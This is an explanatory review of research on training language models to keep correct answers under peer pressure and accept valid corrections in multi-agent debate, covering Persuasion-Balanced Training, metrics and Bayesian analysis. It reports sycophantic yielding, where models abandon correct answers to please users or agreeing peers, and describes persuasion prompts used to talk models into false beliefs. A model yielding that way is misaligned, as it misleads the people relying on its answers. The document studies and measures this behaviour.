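# Does training language models to resist wrong peers and accept right ones carry over to new debates, subjects and persuaders?

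## What the training aims at and how transfer is measured

Language models increasingly work in groups. In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read the answers and arguments of the other models, called peers, and may then revise their own answers. Debate helps only if each model keeps a right answer when a peer argues for a wrong one and drops a wrong answer when a peer argues for the right one. Since 2024 researchers have trained models, mostly open ones of 3 to 70 billion parameters, to do both. Separate tests are needed to find out whether the models still do both when the peers, subject or arguments differ from those in training.

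*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) gives one example of a model accepting a wrong correction and one of a model rejecting a right one. In the first, the model correctly answered that Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley in 1931. Its peer insisted on 1998 and added a plausible story about a deal with the engineering company Vickers, and the model apologised and switched to 1998. In the second, the model was asked who besides Geoff Hurst scored for England in the 1966 World Cup final, and it answered that nobody did. Its peer correctly named Martin Peters and gave the minute of his goal, but the model replied that this was a German own goal and kept its answer. Both models are extreme cases, because the researchers had trained the first only to accept persuasion and the second only to resist it, but ordinary models also make the first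 mistake often.

### Why models yield, and why some yielding is needed

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, measured how often models abandon correct answers when peers agree on a wrong one. They had 23 open models, released between 2023 and 2026, answer questions alone, then told each model that four peers agreed on a particular wrong answer. The models switched to that answer on 22.8% of the questions they had first got right in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The figure was 54.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options.

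The usual explanation for models' deference is that training teaches them to please. Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it to the human ratings that developers use late in training. If raters prefer answers that match what the user already believes, the model learns to agree with users. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) suggests that deference learned this way may spread to other social cues in the prompt.

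That is probably a partial explanation at most. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, compared models from four open families (Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen) before and after the later stages of training, on questions that both versions answered correctly when left alone. The earlier versions gave in at least as often as the later ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. When the peers' arguments appeared in the prompt as if they were the model's own earlier turns, the later training cut Qwen's rate of giving in from 92.0% to 37.9%. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, reached a similar conclusion about agreement with users, a related but distinct habit.

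Some of the effect occurs without a peer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, with no speaker attached, between a model's first and second attempts. Six open models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters lost 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when the prompt only asked them to double-check. Attributing the same wrong answer to an expert panel raised the loss to 79.4%. The effect also depends on how many peers are wrong. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models of up to 4 billion parameters went along with a group of seven wrong peers 27.8% of the time. That rate fell to 25.2% when two of the seven sided with the model and to 3.5% when four did.

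Whether a model gives in to its peers seems to depend more on what it can check for itself than on its size. Across the 57 subjects of MMLU, Hussain and Nielbo found a correlation of −0.92 between how well the models knew a subject and how often they gave in on it, while parameter count did not predict how often they gave in. This suggests that yielding is not simply a defect, since a model with no evidence of its own has good reason to listen to four peers who agree. It goes wrong in these experiments because the researchers set the peers up to be wrong.

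A team also needs members who can change their answers. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) points out that discussion can correct a group whose majority starts out wrong, because the members who are right can convince the rest. This can't happen if the majority never changes its mind. A model that always keeps its answer contributes only its first guess, which a simple vote could have used without any debate.

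### Two rates and one formula

Resistance is the share of initially correct answers that a model keeps after a peer argues for a wrong one. Acceptance is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrects after a peer argues for the right one. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, the paper that introduced the KAIROS benchmark, combine the two into a formula for accuracy. Let p be the share of questions that the model gets right at first, R its resistance and A its acceptance. Then:

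accuracy after discussion = pR + (1 − p)A

Subtracting the initial accuracy p gives the change:

change = (1 − p)A − p(1 − R)

The first term counts errors corrected during the discussion, and the second counts correct answers lost. If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, keeps 80% of those (R) and corrects half of the rest (A), it ends with 56 + 15 = 71, a gain of one point. If the same model starts with 90 right on an easier set, and R and A stay the same, it ends with 72 + 5 = 77, a loss of thirteen points. Discussion helps only when A/(1 − R) is larger than p/(1 − p), where p is the starting accuracy. A model that starts at 80% must therefore correct its errors at more than four times the rate at which it loses correct answers.

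A new subject changes p, so final accuracy can rise or fall even if the model treats its peers exactly as before. Researchers therefore have to report R and A separately, along with p. The two rates are not quite comparable, because researchers measure R on questions the model could answer and A on questions it could not. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) faced this problem in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, which tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Compared with a divided group, unanimous wrong peers raised the loss of correct answers by 47.3 points, while unanimous right peers raised the correction of errors by only 18.8. Qu, Fu and Hu note that part of this gap may come from the questions used to measure correction being harder.

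If R and A follow the definitions above, the formula describes a test in which every peer contradicts the model, though in a real debate peers often agree with it. Song and colleagues compute both rates over all rounds, including those in which peers back the model's answer, so their resistance figures are higher than they would be if every peer disagreed.

Other papers measure much the same two things under different names and slightly different conditions. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) uses explicit suggestions of a right or wrong option. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), a user challenges correct answers without offering anything new, but challenges wrong answers with relevant evidence. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) spreads the persuasion over three turns. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) counts the answers that change after a model sees a peer's reasoning,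 and *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) first excludes the changes a model makes on reflection alone.

| Work | Name on the resistance side | Name on the acceptance side |
|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | resistance | utility |
| Hussain and Nielbo | Resistance | Receptivity |
| *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* | robustness | receptiveness |
| Qu and colleagues; Hu and Qu | harmful revision | beneficial revision |
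| *Wavering Oracles* | flip rate | correct update rate |
| *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* | unsupported-yielding | rational-updating |
| *The Cost of Consensus* | Vulnerability Rate | Recovery Rate |
| *Not All Flips Are Conformity* | harmful peer adoption | beneficial peer adoption |
| Yang and colleagues | regressive sycophancy | progressive sycophancy |
| Kumarappan and Mujoo | yield | (not measured) |

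Metrics whose names suggest damage, such as yield, flip rate or harmful revision, count the answers lost and so correspond to 1 − R. Song and colleagues use "robustness" for a different measure, the relative change in accuracy between answering alone and answering among peers.

### Why one rate is not enough

A model that never changes its answer has perfect resistance but zero acceptance, and its accuracy after discussion stays at its initial value, p. A model that always adopts the peer's answer has perfect acceptance but no resistance. A test that measures only resistance or only acceptance would therefore give one of these models a top score.

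Stengel-Eskin and colleagues showed that training a model only to resist persuasion, or only to accept it, can weaken the other ability. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, only on examples in which it should hold its ground. Their test attacked a correct answer in half the dialogues and offered a correction to a wrong answer in the other half. Resistance doubled from 27.1% to 54.7%, but acceptance fell from 59.2% to 19.4%. Accuracy, which is the average of the two because the halves are equal, fell from 43.2% to 37.1%. Measuring resistance alone would have made the training look successful. When the larger Llama-3.1-70B was trained only for acceptance, its acceptance rose by about 5 points and its resistance fell by about 13. Their remedy, Persuasion-Balanced Training (PBT), uses examples of both kinds.

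Prompt instructions show the same trade-off between resistance and acceptance. Hussain and Nielbo tested five that asked for an immediate answer, including one they wrote to favour neither the model's first answer nor the group's. That one raised resistance on MMLU by 4.9 points but lowered acceptance by 10.7. Asking the models to reason step by step first raised both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only on subjects such as mathematics and physics, where an answer can be worked out. A gain in just one of the two rates is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to tell good peers from bad ones, because it may only have become more or less willing to change its answer.

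Combining the rates into a single score does not solve this problem. *Wavering Oracles* subtracts the flip rate from the correct update rate, which is A − (1 − R) in the notation used here. The stubborn model scores 0 − 0 and the credulous one 1 − 1, so both get zero. The paper therefore keeps the two rates alongside the score.

Models also change their answers without input from peers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* attributes 1,923 answer changes to self-reflection and 960 to conformity in the strict sense. In *The Cost of Consensus*, models that reviewed their own work in isolation did as well as or better than models in debate on a hard subset of MMLU. If a trained model ends a debate with higher accuracy, the training may have only made it better at rechecking its answers, so the natural control is a second attempt without peers.

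### The training methods

Four terms recur in the experiments.

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model a prompt together with a good response and trains it to reproduce that response.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.
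- Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model produces several responses to a question, a rule scores them, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. With a correctness reward, the score depends on whether the final answer is right.
- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap way to carry out any of these. It freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices, the adapters.

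Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used SFT on the preferred responses and then DPO, both with LoRA. Song and colleagues compared SFT with GRPO. In DPO, the balance between resisting and accepting persuasion depends heavily on the mix of preference pairs, and a model trained on a dataset full of refusals will learn to refuse. A correctness reward is the same for keeping a right answer as for abandoning a wrong one, so the balance depends on how often each situation comes up in training and how easily the model finds the right response.

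### What can change between training and test

A model may meet something new in a test in at least seven respects:

- The questions. New questions from the same source are the mildest change, and they rule out little beyond memorised answers.
- The subject, for instance from trivia to commonsense reasoning. This changes p, and it changes what the model can check for itself.
- The answer format: an option letter, a short phrase, or free text with no single correct answer.
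- The partner, which may be a different model, a stronger or weaker one, or a larger group.
- The turn order, meaning which model speaks first and which is first to read the other's view.
- The style of argument. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave up 75.75% of its correct answers when three named peers argued persuasively in Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment, and 30.25% when the arguments for the same wrong answers were deliberately poor.
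- Whether the persuader adapts. Hussain and Nielbo's peers follow a script; a live opponent can read the reply and try another approach.

Two of these often change at once, which makes it impossible to tell which one caused the worse result. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, an open model from 2024, was the steadiest of Hussain and Nielbo's 23 models on both multiple-choice sets, yet it gave up 63.0% of its correct answers on SimpleQA, which differs from those sets in both subject and format.

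A test measures transfer only to what the researchers kept out of training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained on dialogues about trivia and later tested teams on StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions that take several steps. The subject was new, but the partner, Llama-3.1-8B, was one of the two models whose dialogues had supplied the training data. Song and colleagues drew their training and test questions from separate datasets but built the simulated peers in the same way for both, so their results provide evidence about transfer to new questions and subjects, but little about transfer to an unfamiliar kind of peer.

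## How balanced training data are made, and what the model has already seen

In Persuasion-Balanced Training (PBT), two small language models argue about trivia questions, so people don't have to write the dialogues. A program scores each reply by the correct answers it contains and leads to, and the better and worse replies to the same message become training examples. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then tested the trained models in several settings, some closer to this training than others. How close each test actually is depends on which models produced the training dialogues, how they argued and which replies scored higher.

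### Two models argue about trivia

*TriviaQA* (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) contains about 96,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, and PBT takes its questions from the training part. They cover facts such as which politician won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2009 and which fragrant oil comes from the damask rose. Joshi and colleagues examined a sample of 200 by hand and found that about 93% of the answers were titles of Wikipedia articles, often the names of people or places, and another 4% were numbers.

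Answers this short are easy to mark, but they make for an odd debate. A model can't work out who sang a film theme by reasoning; it has to recall the name. An argument probably helps mostly by suggesting a name that the other model recognises as right.

The two speakers are Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2, an open model from late 2023, and Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used two different models so that the answers would differ more often, since persuasion requires a disagreement. Each model first answers without seeing the other's answer, because when the second model could see the first one's answer, it generally adopted it, even on questions where it would have answered differently alone.

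After these opening answers, the models alternate between two roles. The persuader gets three prompts, for arguing by logic, by emotion or by its own credibility. These appeals come from *The Earth is Flat because* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which used them to talk models into false beliefs. In one example, the question is who in the Bible was swallowed by a whale, and the false answer is Noah. The logical appeal cites an extinct species of whale. In the credibility appeal, the speaker claims to have spent a lifetime studying biblical languages. The emotional appeal describes the wonder of the people who first heard the story.

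The listener gets two prompts, one to resist persuasion and one to accept it. The model writes a separate reply to each prompt, so the dialogue branches at each turn, and each new reply is based only on the earlier turns in its own branch. A branch ends when the two models agree or after four turns, including the opening answers.

Most models lean one way on a given question, so a single reply in ordinary conversation would show only that tendency. By using both listener prompts, the researchers usually get one reply that gives in and one that holds out to the same message, and can compare what happens after each.

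Replies may run to several sentences, but scoring requires a short answer. To extract it, PBT borrows a step from *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), an earlier method for teaching models to sound only as confident as they should. It uses a further prompt, with a few worked examples, to have a model extract the final answer from each reply. The program then checks whether that answer appears in TriviaQA's list of accepted phrasings.

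### Scoring the branches

Each reply gets a score equal to its own point, if it has one, plus the scores of all the replies directly below it:

s(y) = correct(y) + sum of s(y′) over the direct replies y′

Here correct(y) is 1 if the answer in reply y is right and 0 if it is wrong. Scoring starts at the ends of the branches and works back to the opening answer.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues illustrate this with the question of who is the only singer to have recorded three James Bond themes. Model A starts with the correct answer, Shirley Bassey, and model B proposes Paul McCartney.

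| Turn | Who replies, and with which prompt | Answer | Own point | Points from below | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, alone | Bassey | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | B, alone | McCartney | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | A, acceptant | McCartney | 0 | none (branch ends) | 0 |
| 3 | A, resistant | Bassey | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | B, logic | Bassey | 1 | none | 1 |
| 4 | B, credibility | McCartney | 0 | none | 0 |
| 4 | B, emotion | Bassey | 1 | none | 1 |

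The three replies at turn 4 all answer A's resistant reply. Two of them are right, so the resistant reply scores 1 + 2 = 3. A's acceptant reply agrees with B on the wrong singer, so that branch ends with a score of 0.

Each training pair consists of two replies to the same message. At turn 3, A's resistant reply scores 3 and its accepting reply scores 0, which gives an example of keeping a right answer. Before turn 4, B had answered McCartney. At turn 4, its two replies naming Bassey each score 1 and the reply that sticks with McCartney scores 0, which gives two examples of giving up a wrong answer. The two replies naming Bassey have the same score, so comparing them gives no training example.

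The scores don't depend on the quality of the arguments. In the paper's example, B's only reason in the emotional reply is that Bassey is much nicer, but that reply still scores higher than the one in which B claims to be an expert and sticks with McCartney. PBT therefore rewards a model for ending on the right answer, whether or not it had a good reason to. A model could do well on such data without learning to tell a sound argument from a poor one, which matters when the arguments contain information the model doesn't already know.

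Adding up points also favours branches that keep going. Suppose A had started with McCartney and B with Bassey. If A concedes at turn 3, the models agree, the branch ends and the concession scores 1. If A refuses, its reply scores 0, but B may then argue for Bassey in answer to all three prompts, which would add 3 points to the refusal's score. The formula alone would then rank A's wrong reply above its concession. Averaging over the replies below would remove this advantage. The final turn does not have the problem, since no replies follow it.

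### From scores to training pairs

Before comparing scores, the researchers use a separate language model to check whether the two replies give different answers, and they keep only the pairs that do. "Shirley Bassey" and "Ms. Bassey", for example, are the same answer, so a pair built from them would teach the model being trained to prefer one form of a name.

The trees produced more examples of resisting than of accepting, so the researchers discarded resisting examples until the two kinds were equal in number. This left 3,554 training pairs. For comparison, LACIE used about 14,000 pairs, made from 10,000 trivia questions.

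When disagreeing is right in half the training pairs and wrong in the other half, the model gains nothing by always disagreeing or always agreeing. To do better than chance, it has to use something that differs between the two kinds of example, and the most obvious candidate is how likely each answer seems. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues later found signs that their trained models use this likelihood.

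The researchers also used the same data to train two controls, one only on the resisting pairs and the other only on the accepting pairs. The training procedure was the same for PBT and both controls, except that the researchers chose the best version of each control using validation examples of its own kind, and the best PBT version using a balanced set. This difference may explain part of the gap between PBT and the controls.

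### Fine-tuning, then preference training

Fine-tuning on the preferred replies comes first, then DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss that the second stage minimises. For one pair it is:

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

Here x is the question with the dialogue so far, y⁺ is the preferred reply and y⁻ is the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability of a reply under the model being trained, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under a frozen reference copy, normally the model as it stood after fine-tuning. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model must stay to the reference. Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs.

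At the start the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then makes A's resistant reply ten times as likely as before and its acceptant reply a tenth as likely. With β at 0.1, a common choice, the expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.1 × (2.30 + 2.30) = 0.46, and the loss falls to 0.49. If the model had moved equally far in the wrong direction, the loss would have risen to 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues show that corrections are larger when the model ranks a pair more badly, so training concentrates on the pairs the model still gets wrong.

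Correctness enters this loss only through the choice of y⁺ and y⁻, so the mix of pairs strongly influences what the model learns.

The fine-tuning stage prepares the model for DPO, which works best when the replies in the pairs are ones the reference model might have written. When the replies come from elsewhere, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model on the preferred ones, so that its own replies become more like those in the data. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the three models that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained, wrote none of the dialogues. It was trained on arguments between two models about a tenth of its size, so its training already involved some transfer from other models' mistakes, expressions of doubt and changes of answer.

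### The balanced test

The balanced test, with its equal halves of attacks and corrections, used held-out trivia questions.

The largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, raised its resistance from 54.5% to 80.4% and its acceptance from 61.5% to 68.7%. Its accuracy on the test, which is the average of the two, rose from 58.0% to about 74.6%. Average accuracy across all three models rose from 48.9% to 63.9%, so the average for the two smaller models must have risen from about 44% to between 58% and 59%.

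After PBT, Mistral-7B's resistance rose, but its acceptance fell from 65.6% to 59.2%, although its training data contained as many examples of accepting as of resisting. Balanced training data therefore did not guarantee that both rates would improve. The reported averages imply that before training, the model kept only about a quarter of its right answers under attack. Since it also corrected about two-thirds of its wrong answers, it was doing little more than agreeing with whoever spoke last. Some loss of acceptance may be unavoidable when training breaks that habit, but it still means that the model turned down more good corrections than before.

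In the two cases described earlier, the controls lost more on one rate than they gained on the other. Only PBT raised overall accuracy in all three models.

This is good evidence that the balance of the data matters, but weak evidence of transfer, because the test changed little besides the questions. The new questions came from the same trivia collection as the training questions, and the test dialogues had the same form as the training dialogues.

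### From two rates to accuracy

A test that is half attacks and half corrections gives the two rates equal weight. This fits a model that starts with half its answers right, but most models in use would start higher on trivia. The formula from the previous section, change = (1 − p)A − p(1 − R), gives the effect for other starting accuracies.

Suppose Llama-3.1-70B answers 73 of 100 questions correctly before the discussion. Without PBT, it abandons 45.5% of those correct answers, about 33, and corrects 61.5% of the other 27, about 17, so its accuracy falls by roughly 17 points. With PBT, it abandons about 14 and corrects about 19, a gain of 4 points. With resist-only training, accuracy falls by about 32 points, which is much worse than with no training.

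That last figure is surprising for a model trained to resist wrong peers. Even if it corrected none of its errors, a loss of 32 points means that it gave up 32 of its 73 right answers, or 44%. Its resistance can't have been much above 56%, barely more than the untrained model's 54.5%. At this size, training on resistance alone seems to have reduced the model's acceptance considerably without improving its resistance much.

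Setting the change to zero gives the initial accuracy at which discussion neither helps nor hurts:

break-even p = A / (A + 1 − R)

The model gains from the discussion below this break-even point and loses above it. PBT raises the break-even point for Llama-3.1-70B from 57.5% to about 78%. The table also gives both calculations for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model and training | Resistance | Acceptance | Break-even initial accuracy | Change from a start of 73% |
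|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 54.5% | 61.5% | 57.5% | −17 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, PBT | 80.4% | 68.7% | 77.8% | +4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 27.1% | 59.2% | 44.8% | −37 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, resist-only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 30.0% | −28 points |

The rows for the smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, show that a training method's measured effect can depend heavily on the model's starting accuracy. Resist-only training made the model worse on the balanced test. Starting from 73% accuracy, however, the trained version would lose fewer points than the untrained one, because it would have many right answers to keep and few errors to correct. The two versions would do equally well at a starting accuracy of about 59%, so tests on easy and hard questions would lead to opposite conclusions about the training.

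PBT has a similar limit. If Llama-3.1-70B kept the same two rates on an easier subject where it started at 90% accuracy, it would lose about 11 points. The rates would probably change too, since models tend to change their answers less often in subjects where they perform well.

All these figures assume that every peer contradicts the model and is right exactly when the model is wrong. If the model starts at 73% accuracy, such a peer would be right only 27% of the time, and few people would choose it as a partner. Real debates should therefore go better than this stress test.

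A different assumption shows how much better. Suppose the peer is right as often as the model, that the two make their mistakes independently, and that the model changes its answer only when a disagreement gives it the chance to lose a right answer or gain one. The change is then:

change = p(1 − p)(A + R − 1)

At 73%, the untrained Llama-3.1-70B now gains about 3 points and the PBT version about 10, so the untrained model's earlier 17-point loss depended as much on the peer as on the model. Real models often make the same mistakes, which leaves fewer disagreements and shrinks the effect further. In the trivia debates that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues actually ran, PBT raised average team accuracy by only 2.5 points.

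### What later tests share with the training

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues put their models through several other tests, and each of them shares something with the training.

| Test | Already in the training | New |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced test on trivia | The source of the questions and the form of the dialogues | The questions themselves |
| Misinformation test of Xu and colleagues | The three appeals, factual questions, dialogues of at most four turns | Messages written by GPT-4, multiple-choice format, other question collections |
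| "Are you sure?" challenge | Keeping a right answer under pressure | No rival answer and no argument for one |
| Trivia debates between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B | Trivia, and Llama-3.1-8B as a speaker | Llama-3.1-70B as a speaker, and a large gap in ability between the partners |
| Debates on StrategyQA (commonsense questions) | Llama-3.1-8B as a speaker, and debate between two models | The subject, and questions that take several steps to answer |

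The overlap is easiest to miss in the misinformation test. PBT took its logical, emotional and credibility prompts from Xu and colleagues and used their test to measure resistance, so the model has been trained on all three kinds of argument before the test. Familiarity with these appeals could explain part of the 38-point fall in Llama-3.1-70B's misinformation rate. Finding out would require a test with other kinds of argument.

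However, the overlap may be smaller than the shared labels suggest. In the paper's example tree, the appeals appear at turn 4 as replies to be compared in scoring, and nobody answers them. At turn 3, model A has to resist a plain statement that the answer is Paul McCartney. If most of the trees look like this, the models practised choosing between appeals more often than resisting them.

The misinformation test differs from the training data in many other ways. Xu and colleagues took their questions from three other collections and turned them into multiple-choice items with a "don't know" option. GPT-4, which writes far better than either of the training speakers, wrote the messages in advance. After each turn, the researchers asked the model the original question again, outside the recorded conversation, because models sometimes express polite agreement with a claim without changing their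 answer. The test uses only questions the model first answers correctly, so every persuader is wrong and the test can't measure whether the model accepts correct persuasion.

In the team debates, a trained Llama-3.1-70B has already learned from the typical errors of its partner, Llama-3.1-8B, and from how that model defends them. It has not seen a debate in which one side knows much more than the other, because the two training speakers were of similar size. In the commonsense debates, a fall in accuracy would point to the new subject, but a success would not show how the model handles an unfamiliar partner.

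Every PBT pair contains two competing answers, because the researchers filtered out all other pairs. The "Are you sure?" challenge offers no second answer, so a model that had only learned to pick the likelier of two answers would have no basis for changing its answer.

No persuader in these tests changes its approach after reading the model's replies, and every task has a short answer to check. In the team debates, every partner either appeared in the training dialogues or belongs to the family of models that produced them.

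## How the trained model decides whether to switch

A model trained on equal numbers of examples of keeping and giving up an answer needs some way to tell when to do each. The balance between the two should last in a new setting if the model relies on its own knowledge and that knowledge is good enough there, but it will probably disappear if the model relies on something peculiar to trivia dialogues between two small models. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues looked for what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B, once trained with PBT, switches its answer.

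### What predicts a switch

They selected turns from the balanced trivia test in which the trained model had answered A and its peer had answered B. They kept only those in which the trained model then switched to B or repeated A exactly. They then fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that turns a weighted sum of features into the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It used six features to predict whether the trained model switched.

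| Feature | How the researchers measured it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the question | Spread (entropy) of 20 answers sampled from the untrained model | −0.64 |
| Plausibility of the model's own answer | Log-probability of A after the words "Final answer:" | 0.36 (significant) |
| Plausibility of the peer's answer | Log-probability of B after the same words | −0.36 (significant) |
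| Confidence expressed in the model's own turn | Rating of how confident the text sounds | −0.23 |
| Confidence expressed in the peer's turn | The same rating | 0.06 |
| Correctness of the peer's answer | Comparison with the accepted answers | 0.15 |

According to the paper's text, the model switches when the peer's answer is likely and its own is unlikely, but the published regression weights have the opposite signs. These signs would make sense if the regression predicted keeping the answer rather than switching.

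The regression predicted the model's choice correctly 96.4% of the time on held-out data. With only the two plausibilities as features, accuracy was 95.9%, so the other four features together added half a percentage point. Uncertainty has the largest weight in the table, but it was not statistically significant. The weights on the two plausibilities are equal and opposite, which suggests that the model decides based on their ratio, switching when the peer's answer seems sufficiently more likely than its own.

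Whether the peer was right had no significant effect once the regression included plausibility. The trained model has no separate way to tell whether an answer is true, so a wrong answer that seems likely should persuade it about as well as a right one. Relying on plausibility works on trivia because the right answer usually seems more likely, even to a model that failed to produce it.

The peer's tone didn't matter either, probably because of the training prompts. Every persuader was told that its own answer was right and the other was wrong, whether or not that was true. Persuaders with right and wrong answers therefore had the same instruction to sound sure, so the model had little to gain from using confidence as a cue. A partner whose confidence did track its accuracy would be unlike those the model trained with.

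Untrained models don't simply follow the more confident speaker either. When the four wrong peers in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment said they were absolutely certain, models gave up 18.6% of their correct answers on MMLU and 58.3% on SimpleQA, compared with 22.8% and 71.0% when the peers just stated their answer.

The regression's 96% accuracy is impressive only if guessing would be much less accurate. The paper gives no figure for guessing, but its other results allow an estimate. The trained model's resistance and acceptance were both a little over 60%, so if it nearly always either kept A or adopted B, it switched in about half the cases. Guessing would then be right about half the time, far less often than the regression.

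Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did not run the regression on the untrained model, so PBT may have taught the rule or only strengthened one that Llama-3.1-8B already followed. They also do not make clear whether the dialogue came before the words "Final answer:" when they measured plausibility. If it did, the probabilities already included the effect of the peer's argument, and predicting the final answer from them would be much less impressive. The result also comes from only one 8-billion-parameter model and one set of questions.

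### What an ideal listener would add

Comparing the two answers leaves out how often the other speaker is right, which people normally consider. Bayes' theorem shows how to include it.

Suppose a question has two options. The model answers A, and its own knowledge gives probabilities P(A) and P(B). The peer, who is right with probability r, answers B. If B is correct, the peer had a probability r of naming it. If A is correct, the peer named B by mistake, which had probability 1 − r. Assuming that the peer's mistakes are independent of the model's, the odds after hearing the peer are:

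odds of B over A = [P(B) / P(A)] × [r / (1 − r)]

The model should switch when these odds exceed 1, which means:

P(B) / P(A) > (1 − r) / r

With only two options, this reduces to switching whenever the peer's reliability is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer.

Suppose the model gives its own answer a 70% chance and the other answer, B, a 30% chance. The odds of B start at 3 to 7, or 0.43.

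| The peer's accuracy | Factor r / (1 − r) | Odds of B afterwards | Probability of B | Ideal listener | Comparing plausibility alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3.86 | 79% | switches | keeps A |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.64 | 39% | keeps A | keeps A |

A model that compares only how plausible the two answers are treats both peers in the same way. It is right to ignore the weaker peer, but when it ignores the stronger one, it keeps an answer that now has only a 21% chance of being correct. It can also switch when it should keep its answer. If the model had come to find B slightly more likely than A, at 60% to 40%, and the peer arguing for B was right only 30% of the time, the model would switch to B. The ideal listener would keep A, because the peer's low accuracy reduces the odds of B against A from 1.5 to 0.64.

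The factor grows with the number of options. On a four-option question, a mistaken peer could have chosen any of three wrong answers, so if those are equally tempting, the factor is 3r / (1 − r). A peer with 60% accuracy then multiplies the odds by 4.5 instead of 1.5. When several peers agree, each one multiplies the odds again, but only if they make their mistakes independently. On the two-option question, four independent peers with 60% accuracy would give a factor of about 5, enough to overturn the 70% answer above, but four copies of one model with that accuracy would still give only 1.5.

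In this notation, PBT appears to teach the model to apply the same factor to every peer. That was reasonable given the training data. The dialogues carried no information about how reliable a speaker was, and the researchers had balanced the examples so that the peer was right in half of them, which corresponds to a factor of 1.

It isn't clear that untrained models weigh reliability much better. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this kind of calculation to test Google's Gemma 3 and several other models in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. Each model chose between two latitudes for a city, then read the answer of a fictitious adviser model, whose accuracy the prompt stated as anything from 50% to 100%. In the formula, agreement and disagreement from the same adviser carry equal weight in opposite directions, but the models gave disagreement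 much more weight. They were also less likely to change their answers when they could see them. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid its first answer and 13.1% when the prompt showed it.

Another difficulty is that an overconfident model could apply the ideal rule perfectly and still reject good advice. Kumaran and colleagues measured Gemma's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the two answer options. To make these match how often Gemma was right, they had to soften them considerably, so that raw odds of 100 to 1 would become about 4 to 1. Advice from an adviser with 85% accuracy shifts the odds by a factor of 5.7, which is enough to overturn odds of 4 to 1 but far too little to overturn 100 to 1. Overconfidence of this kind doesn't affect the plausibility rule, since softening the probabilities never changes which of two answers is more likely.

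In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in how models weigh news sources. They asked 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then showed them a true or false figure attributed to a real news outlet. The models moved their answers further for reliable outlets than for unreliable ones about as often as chance would predict. An outlet's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though both effects were weak. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards figures that would improve their answers, but no better at favouring reliable outlets. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models from several families and release years drifted far from the correct Bayesian probabilities after only a few pieces of evidence.

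PBT improved the model's use of one half of the formula and left its use of the other half about the same, so it probably didn't remove the missing factor.

### What instructions can change

The plausibility rule also helps explain an experiment with prompts. A model that compares its own answer with a peer's switches only when the peer's seems better by more than some threshold. An instruction to stand firm raises that threshold, so the model keeps more of its right answers but also more of its wrong ones. Resistance therefore goes up and acceptance goes down.

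In August 2026, Hussain and Nielbo found this pattern in 23 open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters, tested on MMLU, GPQA and SimpleQA. They compared six ways of reducing conformity, four of them from earlier work. The table gives the change in each rate on MMLU, in percentage points.

| Method | What it changes | Resistance | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | One of the four peers gives a different wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
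| Question Distillation | The model should focus on the question and ignore the peers' framing | +5.1 | −5.8 |
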